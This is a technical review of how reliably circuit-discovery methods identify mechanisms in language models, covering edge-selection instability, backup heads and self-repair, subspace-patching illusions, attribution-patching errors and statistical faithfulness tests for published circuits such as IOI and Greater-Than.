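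Selecting edges with a cut-off can turn small uncertainties in their effects into large differences between circuits. Suppose the last place in a circuit goes to the higher-scoring of two edges, whose true average effects are 0.101 and 0.099. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.01 and the errors are independent, the weaker edge will score higher about 44% of the time. Both effects are clearly real, but the circuit changes almost half the time. If hundreds of edges lie this close to the cut-off, the overlap between circuits can be low even though the scores are precise.

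Méloux and colleagues partly accept this. They write that averaging and selection amplify small fluctuations into structural differences, and that an index weighted by importance might reveal a stable core. Unstable circuits therefore don't show that the effects are unstable. But they are still right to warn that the edges selected on one dataset are a poor guide to which edges would be selected on another.

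A researcher can tell the two explanations apart by splitting the templates in half and running the analysis on each half. If the average scores are close but the selected circuits differ, the cut-off is responsible. If the averages also differ, the analysis needs more templates. The gradient estimates can also be wrong in the same way on both halves, which only exact patching would reveal.

### Different edges with similar behaviour

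In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits with different edges also behave differently. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model had to produce the target word.

One study kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. For each condition, the researchers drew three sets of words and searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time if patching them changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The searches produced 75 circuits.

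The average overlap in the smallest and largest models was as follows:

| Model | Jaccard within a band | Jaccard between bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

Changing word frequency altered the selected edges only slightly more than drawing new words from the same frequency band did. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from a band. Yet when the researchers tested circuits on another draw of words from the same band, average accuracy was 99–102% of what it was on the words used to find them.

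Edges that appeared in only one condition were especially unreliable, since 87–93% turned up in just one of the three draws. Most also lay near or beyond the cut-off. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by EAP-IG score, 59–84% of these edges fell outside a top list the same size as the circuit. This supports the view that much of the instability arises when edges are selected for the circuit.

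Their results also show why it is a mistake to keep only the edges that appear in every condition. In Pythia-1.4B, edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding those found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model larger than 70 million parameters. When a model has several routes for the same information, a search may keep a different route each time, and keeping only the edges common to every search would then discard them all.

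The method could have missed real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it on small transformers trained to follow two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of the trained models, a separate test confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A second experiment, on subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models, again found different edges that performed largely interchangeably.

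The title's claim of one mechanism is still a little too strong. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. Even so, a common-word circuit alone lacks something that the model needs for rare words. Similar accuracy also can't prove that two circuits compute the answer the same way, since different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

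### Comparing scores without selecting edges

Comparing the scores of all edges directly avoids the cut-off. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, did this for addition in Gemma-2-2B. Each of the two numbers being added had one to eight digits, which gave 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun scored all the edges in the model (more than 79,000), then used rank correlation to measure how similar the edge rankings were across combinations.

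When Sun linked cells with a correlation of at least 0.6, the cells formed about five groups, including problems with equally long numbers, problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number. Accuracy also differed across these groups. Reversing the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed it by more than 20 percentage points, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum. An average over all 64 cells would have hidden both patterns.

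The number of groups depends on the chosen correlation threshold. At 0.4 all the cells formed one group, and most of the separate groups appeared between 0.58 and 0.79. Rank correlation also counts the order of thousands of negligible edges, so it can be low even when the strongest components agree, as in the Llama-3.1-70B comparison described earlier.

To interpret a correlation of 0.6 between two kinds of addition, we therefore need to know the correlation between two separate samples of the same kind. If that is 0.95, the model processes the two kinds differently, but if it is 0.62, there is little difference to explain. Sun's main pattern is probably real, because noise alone is unlikely to produce groups that follow the lengths of the numbers so closely. The link to accuracy is a correlation, which Sun suggests is only potentially causal.

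### Changing the settings

The result can also depend on analysis choices, such as how to estimate effects, whether to combine them by sum or median, and what to patch in. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these choices on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each task, they took the most central of the seven circuits as a reference and measured its overlap with the others.

| Task | Lowest overlap with the reference | Circuit sizes, in edges | Circuit error |
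|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.071 | 3–12 | 0.69–0.82 |
| Greater-Than | 0.086 | 10–33 | 0.19–0.41 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.531 | 16–25 | 0.73–0.76 |

At the lowest values, the circuits had almost nothing in common. On IOI, an index of 0.071 corresponds to a six-edge and a nine-edge circuit that share only one edge. But all seven IOI circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so the comparison mainly shows that none of these settings found a good circuit.

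Greater-Than is more informative, because six of the seven circuits had an error of about 0.20. Changing two settings at once gave the lowest overlap, with only three edges shared between circuits of 28 and 10 edges. Changing just the patched-in activations gave circuits of 28 and 16 edges with a Jaccard index of 0.571, which implies that the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller. A difference in size lowers the index just as a disagreement about which edges matter does, so it helps to report the number of shared edges too.

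Méloux and colleagues varied many settings together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than. The 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges (1.4%), but just seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The choice of settings therefore mostly affected which edges were selected from this small set. A table of how often each edge was selected would show this much better than any single circuit.

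*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) bases a method on such frequencies. The method takes one graph of estimated effects between a model's features for a given prompt and prunes it under many thresholds. An edge's stability is the share of thresholds it survives, and the consensus circuit contains only the edges that survive them all. With 25 combinations of thresholds, the average influence of edges that survived every time was about 70 times that of edges that survived once.

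Much of that relationship follows from the pruning rule. The thresholds are based on cumulative influence, the share of the total that the retained parts account for. Suppose one rule keeps the largest edges until they make up 80% of all influence, and another continues to 95%. Every edge that survives both rules is at least as large as any edge that survives only the second, whatever the model computes. CIRCUS applies separate thresholds to features and edges, so this ordering is not always guaranteed, but the factor of 70 is not independent evidence that stable edges matter more.

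Parekh's intervention tests are better evidence. The rank correlation between stability and the effect of removing an edge was only 0.29, though that analysis used just three settings, which limits how finely stability can vary. In a patching test on 20 prompts, the average shift towards the donor's answer was:

| Features patched | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Consensus circuit | 19.4 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 6.8 |
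| Same number, matched on influence | 1.6 |
| All features kept by any setting | 34.2 |

The consensus features had a much larger effect than features with similar influence, a result the pruning rule does not guarantee. Oddly, though, the influence-matched features had a smaller effect than random ones. Either influence is a poor guide to the effect of patching, or the matching produced an unusually weak comparison group.

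A consensus across settings also adds no information if each threshold is stricter than the last, because the edges that pass all of them are exactly those that pass the strictest one. Parekh found this on all 50 prompts tested with Gemma-2-2B. Combining strict feature thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and the reverse, reduced the number of prompts where this happened to 8.

An edge can pass every threshold in a well-chosen set and still matter only for the prompt it was tested on. To test stability across both prompts and settings, a researcher can resample whole templates and repeat the selection under several reasonable settings for each sample. The researcher can then compare how often each component is selected under each setting to see whether its selection depends on the prompts, the analysis or neither.

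## Strong, repeatable effects that still mislead

An effect can keep its size and sign on every template and still lead a researcher to the wrong circuit. A component that contributes heavily to the model's behavior can have a small effect when patched because another component compensates for it. A patch can also have a large effect through a route that the model never normally uses, and a gradient estimate of the effect can be wrong in the same way on every prompt. Testing more prompts makes the measurements more precise but doesn't correct these errors.

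### Components that need or replace each other

In the toy circuit described earlier, component C needs correct input either from both A and B (an AND arrangement) or from just one of them (an OR arrangement). If C writes the answer to the output and its contribution is worth 4 logits, the effects are:

| Arrangement | Direction | A alone | B alone | C alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
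| AND | Noising | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | Denoising | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OR | Noising | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OR | Denoising | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Noising finds A and B only in the AND arrangement, and denoising finds them only in the OR arrangement. In every row, patching A and B together has the full effect, so comparing joint and single patches shows how the two are related:

interaction = joint effect − effect of A − effect of B

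If A and B contributed independently, the interaction would be zero. It is +4 where single patches detect neither component, and −4 where each single patch appears to account for the whole behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical AND circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. If the corrupted prompt contains random words, noising finds both the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" corrupted.

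GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so testing every pair takes about 70 times as many patched runs as testing each head alone. A researcher usually needs some reason to suspect a particular pair before testing it.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Backup heads, which take over when other heads fail, resemble an OR arrangement but are harder to find. On a clean prompt, the main head works and the backup contributes almost nothing, so noising the backup changes little. Denoising it also changes little, because the backup was idle in the clean run that supplied the activation. The backup's effect appears only when the patch also disables the main head.

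McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with activations from other prompts. They then compared two quantities:

- The **direct effect** is the change in the answer's logit when every other component keeps its original output.
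- The **total effect** is the change when later components can respond. An ordinary patch measures this.

For attention layers in the middle of the model, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer contributing more. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit but now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only cause of backup behaviour. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused it.

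The 70% figure, which Heimersheim and Nanda cite in their discussion of backup heads, is for whole layers in one model. It shouldn't be used to correct the effect of a single head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured single heads in several model families on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

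If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied between heads and, for the same head, from almost none on some tokens to more than the head's own contribution on others. When self-repair exceeded the contribution, replacing the head's output raised the logit. Rushing and Nanda reject the idea that self-repair makes up for 70% of every late head's contribution.

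They also found that some repair needs no backup component at all. The model's final rescaling divides the last token's vector by a factor S, which depends on the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains grows. For a head with nothing but the rescaling after it, the change is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

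If a logit is 15, a head directly adds 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair, but they measured the logit of a single token. With a logit difference of 3.34, the same rescaling would restore only about 0.07, which is another reason to prefer logit difference.

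Zeroing a head makes the problem worse than patching it does. In Pythia-160M, zeroing one head lowered the scaling factor on all of the tokens where that head contributed most, while patching in its output from unrelated text lowered the factor on 91% of them.

### Telling a backup from an eraser

A large direct effect with a small total effect doesn't prove that a backup exists. A later component may simply cancel whatever the first one writes, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. In the simplest version of each case, component A writes +1 to the answer. An eraser writes −1 in response, while a backup writes +1 only if A is missing:

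| Component B | Normal output | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing A leaves the output unchanged whether B is an eraser, which cancels A's contribution, or a backup, which replaces it when A is removed. This null result fairly describes A's net contribution to the answer if B is an eraser, but hides A's normal role in producing the answer if B is a backup. Removing both A and B distinguishes the cases, because the output falls only if B is a backup.

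Many current models show cancellation between layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern, so experience with GPT-2 may be a poor guide to the models that do.

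When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's output from the input to the next layer, the next layer often boosted the missing direction instead of opposing it. They caution that this boosting may be a separate self-repair mechanism. They measured directions in the residual stream rather than effects on an answer, so we can't use their result to estimate how much a given patching effect shrinks.

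To look for backups of a particular head, a researcher can do the following:

1. Noise the main head alone, and record the direct effect of every later head.
2. List the later heads that support the answer more than they did in the clean run, or oppose it less.
3. Noise the main head and the listed heads together, using activations from the corrupted run.
4. Repeat the joint patch with the main head and the same number of randomly chosen later heads.

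Suppose patching the main head alone has an effect of 0.3, a suspected backup alone has 0, and the two together have 1.0, so the interaction is 0.7. If the main head and a random head together have an effect of only 0.35, the interaction isn't just a result of disturbing more of the model.

The joint patch has to include the backups. Removing all three name movers did little damage in GPT-2 small because their backups were still working. Some heads on the list will be negative heads that have less to suppress. In the clean run, negative heads oppose the answer, while backups contribute almost nothing.

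This search covers only heads that write directly to the answer. If a head works by steering the name movers' attention, its backup will do the same, and neither will have much direct effect. The researcher can then measure how much the name movers attend to the right name instead.

### A patch that creates its own pathway

Large effects can mislead too, especially when the patch changes only part of a component's activation. Researchers do this because a feature such as "the repeated name comes first" may be spread over many neurons and correspond to a direction in the activation vector, not to any single neuron. For a direction v of length 1, the patch is

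patched activation = original + (donor's value along v − original's value along v) × v

Patching along a direction v changes only the activation's component along v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching has the desired effect on the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can go wrong, using a network with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

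y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is zero for every input.

Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The original activation is (1, 0, 1) and the donor's is (5, 0, 5).
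2. Their values along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding 4/√2 times v changes the activation by (2, 2, 0), to (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network now gives the donor's output, as it would if the patch had replaced the third neuron's value, but that neuron still has its original value of 1. The disconnected neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch used that difference to activate the dormant neuron. Replacing the full values of the first two neurons instead gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

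Real MLP layers have many spare dimensions that make this possible. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on anything later. These dimensions make up the layer's null space, and the remaining ones, which affect its output, make up its row space.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the IOI task to look for the direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched the eighth MLP layer, counting from zero, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter much, and the residual stream just after it. The donor prompt had the two names in the other order. The score is the average percentage fall in the logit difference, so 100% corresponds to a model with no preference between the names:

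| What the patch changed | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they can't read | 0% | 13.9% |

(Nothing in this residual stream is unreadable by every later component, so for that column they used what the three name movers can read.)

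In the MLP layer, patching the direction had a substantial effect although patching the whole activation had almost none, and most of the effect vanished without the unreadable part. The effect still held up when Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so none of the checks on prompt variation would have shown that it was misleading. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

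### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), researchers who had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that directions of this kind are facts about distributed representations, and that even a good direction can lie partly in the null space. As an example, they split the direction of the toy network's third neuron, (0, 0, 1), into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the row-space part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the row-space test would reject the neuron that carries the signal.

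The 20% figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and once the row-space part is rescaled to that length, it keeps the full effect. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. But the supposedly illusory direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling. The toy network has only one output, so its row space is a single line and every row-space patch is the same. Results from this network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real model.

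Their other objection is that the effect on IOI is too weak to matter. Patching the MLP direction made the model predict the other name only 4.2% of the time, whereas DAS had given them success rates around 85% on a different task. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that moves the logit difference halfway matters even if it can't change the model's prediction alone.

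Both sides agree that the patch changes the output. For someone looking for the circuit the model normally uses, the whole-activation result is the strongest evidence against the MLP direction. If that layer normally sent the name movers information about which name came first, replacing its entire activation should have moved the answer in the same direction as the partial patch did. Compensation inside the layer could in principle hide such a role, but the success with random weights makes a learned role less likely.

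Makelov and colleagues say that a faithful direction's values must clearly separate the two kinds of prompt, and that later components must read from the direction. The residual-stream direction met both requirements. Its cosine similarity with the direction the name movers' attention is most sensitive to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also traced the residual-stream direction back to the earlier heads that write to it and examined how it behaves on ordinary web text.

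The residual stream may be less prone to the problem because all earlier information at a token has to pass through it. For a direction inside an MLP layer, a researcher should report the effects of patching the whole layer and of patching the row-space part of the direction alone. An ordinary sweep of whole heads avoids this particular problem because each patch inserts an activation that the head produced on another prompt.

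### Following the signal along a path

Patching a whole head can still leave its role unclear. In the IOI circuit, four heads in layers 7 and 8 tell the name movers which position to avoid, and the name movers copy the other name. Patching either group changes the answer, but only the name movers write it. Path patching separates the two roles by letting a change in one component, the sender, reach only one other, the receiver:

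1. Save the sender's output on the corrupted prompt.
2. Run the clean prompt with that output inserted, but hold every component between the sender and the receiver at its clean value. Record the receiver's new output.
3. Run the clean prompt again, replacing only the receiver's output with the recorded one, and let everything later recompute.

The researcher can measure the sender's direct effect on the logits by inserting its corrupted output and holding all later components at their clean values.

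Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish mediation, in which A affects the answer only through B, from amplification, in which A also affects it directly while B boosts or reduces the signal. With invented effects, the difference looks like this:

| Patch | Mediation | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch of A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Path from A straight to the answer | 0 | 0.6 |
| Path from A through B | 1.0 | 0.4 |

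Denoising and noising also give different information about paths. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, denoising only has to restore two paths, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head passes on a clean signal once its input is clean. In noising, the path from the head to the neuron must also stay clean, so noising tests the whole circuit.

Holding other components fixed also prevents them from compensating for the patch. The effects of separate paths may therefore not add up to the effect of an ordinary patch, and a direct path with a larger effect than the ordinary patch is a sign of self-repair or erasure. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches and using path patching only after finding candidate components to connect.

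### How attribution patching goes wrong

The gradient formula behind attribution patching comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. Let L(a) be the logit difference on the clean prompt when a component has activation a. Near the clean activation, the expansion gives

L(corrupted) ≈ L(clean) + (corrupted − clean) · gradient of L at clean

The noising effect is L(clean) − L(corrupted), so rearranging gives

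noising effect ≈ (clean − corrupted) · gradient of L at clean

The dot multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results.

The linear estimate ignores curvature, which matters most where a function has saturated, or flattened out, as attention often does. Suppose a head chooses between two names, and its attention weight on the right one is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the difference between their attention scores. The head adds twice that weight to the logit difference. On the clean prompt s is 6 and the weight is 0.998. On the corrupted prompt s is −6 and the weight is 0.002. The true effect is 1.99 logits, but the slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimate is 2 × 12 × 0.0025, or about 0.06. It misses 97% of the effect on every prompt where the head's attention is this saturated.

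The estimate can also be too large. If s starts at 0, where the curve is steepest, and the patch raises it to 12, the contribution rises by 1 logit but the estimated change is 6.

AtP*, the version by Kramár and colleagues, addresses two causes of missed components. The first is saturated attention. For the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends, AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens afterwards. The second is cancellation. If a component's direct effect is +1.0 and its effect through later layers is −0.9, a small error in either can reduce the estimated total to zero. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute sizes of the estimates. This keeps the component on the list, but the average has no sign, so an exact patch is needed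 to tell whether the component helps or hurts.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) passes the logit difference backwards through the network using rules that treat some nonlinear operations as linear. For example, it holds the rescaling factor constant and treats a neuron's nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed number. The method still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

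They compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates are perfectly proportional to the exact effects, apart from a constant shift. These are four of their eight models, with attribution patching listed as AtP:

| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
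| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP was closer to exact patching than plain attribution patching was in every comparison except attention in GPT-2 small. The improvement was largest for MLP layers in the GPT-2 models, where attribution patching is especially inaccurate at the first layer. In GPT-2 large, attribution patching's MLP scores had essentially no relation to the exact ones.

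The results are much less reassuring for Qwen2-7B, the largest model Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested. The correlation of 0.549 means that RelP accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the exact effects. Even a high correlation wouldn't guarantee accurate sizes, since estimates that were always half the true effect would still have a correlation of 1. The comparison also covered only IOI and left out AtP*, so it doesn't show whether RelP or AtP* is better.

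There is little reason to estimate effects for the heads of GPT-2 small, because an exact sweep takes only 146 runs per prompt pair. In a larger model, researchers can use estimates to shortlist components, but they should measure the size and sign of every reported effect with exact patches. Patching a shortlist of 200 components exactly takes 202 runs per pair. The shortlist should include components that the estimate is likely to get wrong, such as the first MLP layer and heads with saturated attention, along with a random sample of low scorers. If several of those low scorers have large exact effects, the estimate has missed too much and researchers need to patch more of the model exactly.

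## Testing the whole circuit against random alternatives

Calling a list of components a circuit means claiming that they produce the behaviour together, without relying on the rest of the model. Single patches can show that each component has a real, repeatable effect, but they don't test this claim because the rest of the model works normally during each patch.

Suppose nine heads have passed every check so far. In the running example, the logit difference is 3.34 in the clean run and −3.20 in the corrupted run. A researcher keeps the nine heads, patches everything else, and gets a logit difference of 0.40. The nine heads recover (0.40 + 3.20)/6.54, or 55% of the gap. All nine may be real members, but the list is missing something, such as backup heads that single patches can't detect or dozens of heads with effects below the cut-off. A list can also be too long. The full model always recovers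 100%, so a high score means little if the researcher reached it by continuing to add components.

### Running the circuit on its own

The basic test works like this:

1. Fix the circuit, the measure and the score that would count as failure.
2. Take prompt pairs that played no part in the search.
3. For each pair, run the full model on both prompts and save the corrupted activations.
4. Run the clean prompt again, inserting corrupted activations everywhere outside the circuit. The components inside it recompute from whatever reaches them.
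5. Compare the resulting logit difference with those of the two ordinary runs.

Rai and colleagues used these three runs in their work on closing brackets. To save computation, they searched only for attention heads and kept every MLP layer in the circuit. Their scores are evidence only about the heads, because the search could not remove MLP layers.

There are four versions of the test, which Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out according to the starting run and the part that the researcher patches:

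| Starting run | What the researcher patches | Result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Everything outside the circuit | The behaviour survives |
| Clean | The circuit | The behaviour breaks |
| Corrupted | The circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

A circuit can pass a test that patches it into a corrupted run more easily than one that patches everything outside it in a clean run. A clean activation patched into a head reaches every later component, including through connections that the proposed circuit leaves out. If the researcher instead corrupts every edge outside the circuit, clean information can only travel through the circuit.

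A held-out score should also be compared with other circuits' scores on the same kind of prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to build IOI circuits from 5% of GPT-2's edges. The circuit found on BABA prompts had a faithfulness of 0.12 on BABA and −0.25 on ABBA, and the circuit found on ABBA prompts scored 0.20 on BABA and −0.12 on ABBA. ABBA prompts were harder for both circuits, so the first circuit's lower score on them isn't enough to show that it failed to transfer. All four scores are also poor, so they are weak evidence of how a working circuit would transfer.

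### Tests that presume the circuit is good

It's hard to tell whether a faithfulness of 87% is high, because it isn't obvious what to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed this problem with five statistical tests, which they applied to six published circuits.

Two of the circuits are synthetic. They come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The other four come from trained models. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The Induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The Docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

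Three of the tests are "idealised", meaning their null hypothesis is that the circuit has some ideal property. A small p-value therefore counts against the circuit, and passing only means that the data didn't expose a flaw.

**Equivalence.** If the circuit does the task as well as the full model, each should get the higher score about half the time. The null hypothesis is

|P(circuit scores higher) − 1/2| < 0.1

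so the circuit's true share of wins has to lie between 40% and 60%. The circuit beat the model on 3% of inputs for Induction, 7% for Greater-Than, 10% for Docstring and 24% for IOI. All four failed.

This test ignores the size of the difference between the circuit's score and the model's. A circuit that reproduced 99% of the model's logit difference on every prompt would fail, because it would never score higher than the model. A circuit that was 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. Read literally, the formula would even reject a perfect copy of the model. The Tracr circuits match the model's output exactly, so Shi and colleagues count them as passing without running the test.

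If the circuit performs the whole task, the model without it should contain no information about the task. To test this **independence**, the researcher patches the circuit, scores the rest of the model on each prompt, and checks whether those scores are statistically related to the full model's. Shuffling the prompts many times gives the null distribution. The Induction circuit passed (p = 0.67), as did the Tracr circuits. The IOI and Docstring circuits failed (p = 0.01 for both), as did the Greater-Than circuit (p rounds to 0.000).

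The two scores can remain related even if the leftover model can't do IOI at all. For example, if GPT-2 leans towards "Mary" in any sentence, both scores will be higher on prompts where "Mary" is right. The induction circuit's pass is also weak evidence, because the dataset had only 40 sequences and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real flaw.

The circuit should be **minimal**, meaning it has no unnecessary edges. Removing almost any edge changes the score slightly, so the researcher needs to know how much removing a useless edge changes it.

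### Comparing a circuit edge with a random one

Nobody has a supply of edges known to be useless, so Shi and colleagues make some:

1. Add a random path from the input to the output, with at least one edge that the circuit didn't have.
2. Remove one of the new edges and record the average absolute change in the score.
3. Repeat this with thousands of random paths.
4. Remove a real edge from the original circuit and see how many of the random changes its own change exceeds.

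The null hypothesis is that the real edge beats more than 90% of the random ones. If it beats significantly fewer than 90% after a Bonferroni correction, the edge counts as unnecessary. The circuit fails if any of its edges is unnecessary.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
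| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In the caption of the published results, a tick means a rejected null hypothesis. This contradicts the text and the p-values, so the table above follows the text. The Docstring result is unclear because the main text lists the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones.

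The test was also stricter for the larger circuits, because Shi and colleagues used 10,000 random edges for IOI and Greater-Than but only 1,000 for the others. With 10,000 draws, an edge that beats 87% of random edges is ten standard errors below 90% and clearly fails. With 1,000 draws, the same edge is about three standard errors below, which may not be significant after correcting for the many edges tested.

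The method also assumes that a random path does nothing, but the path could run through a backup head. Because the method removes one edge at a time, two edges that can replace each other will both look unnecessary.

A real circuit can fail an idealised test, because a circuit from a trained model is an approximation and, with enough prompts, any small discrepancy becomes statistically significant. Failures are more useful for working out how to fix a circuit than for rejecting it. Shi and colleagues removed the least important edges first and found that they could drop about half of the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% of the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness, so both circuits included unnecessary edges. Failing the independence test suggests the opposite problem, that the circuit is missing part of the mechanism.

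### Beating random circuits

The null hypothesis of the other two tests is instead that the circuit is nothing special, so a small p-value is evidence in the circuit's favor.

The sufficiency test compares the circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit from random walks between the input and the output, adding paths until it reached a chosen size. They drew 100 random circuits and required strong evidence that the real circuit would be more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits, which meant it had to beat 96 of the 100.

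The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges, and the Docstring and Induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30%. These results show that the published circuits are not arbitrary subnetworks.

Beating random circuits is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit can contain most of the model's edges and still fail at the task. Suppose a task needs 20 particular edges, and a random circuit includes each edge independently with a probability of 0.9. It will contain all 20 only 12% of the time. If the task needs 100 edges, the figure is 0.003%.

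Random circuits of the same size are even easier to beat. A random set of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads contains all three name movers only about once in 190 draws, so a proposed circuit could beat nearly every such set just by including those three, whatever its other heads were. A fairer comparison would keep the strongest heads and randomise the others. If the 26 heads do no better than the three name movers plus 23 random heads, there is no evidence that the other 23 belong in the circuit.

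Random circuits are still useful for finding the bottom of the faithfulness scale. *Query Circuits* (2025) searches for the circuit behind a model's answer to an individual prompt. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC Challenge, random circuits had a faithfulness of about 0.1 to 0.2 rather than 0, and so did the complements (what remains of the model after removing each circuit). A circuit that scored 0.2 on those tasks would therefore be no better than a random one.

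Shi and colleagues' partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. When the random edges came from outside the circuit, removing the real circuit did significantly more damage for all four circuits from trained models. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, the Docstring circuit no longer passed.

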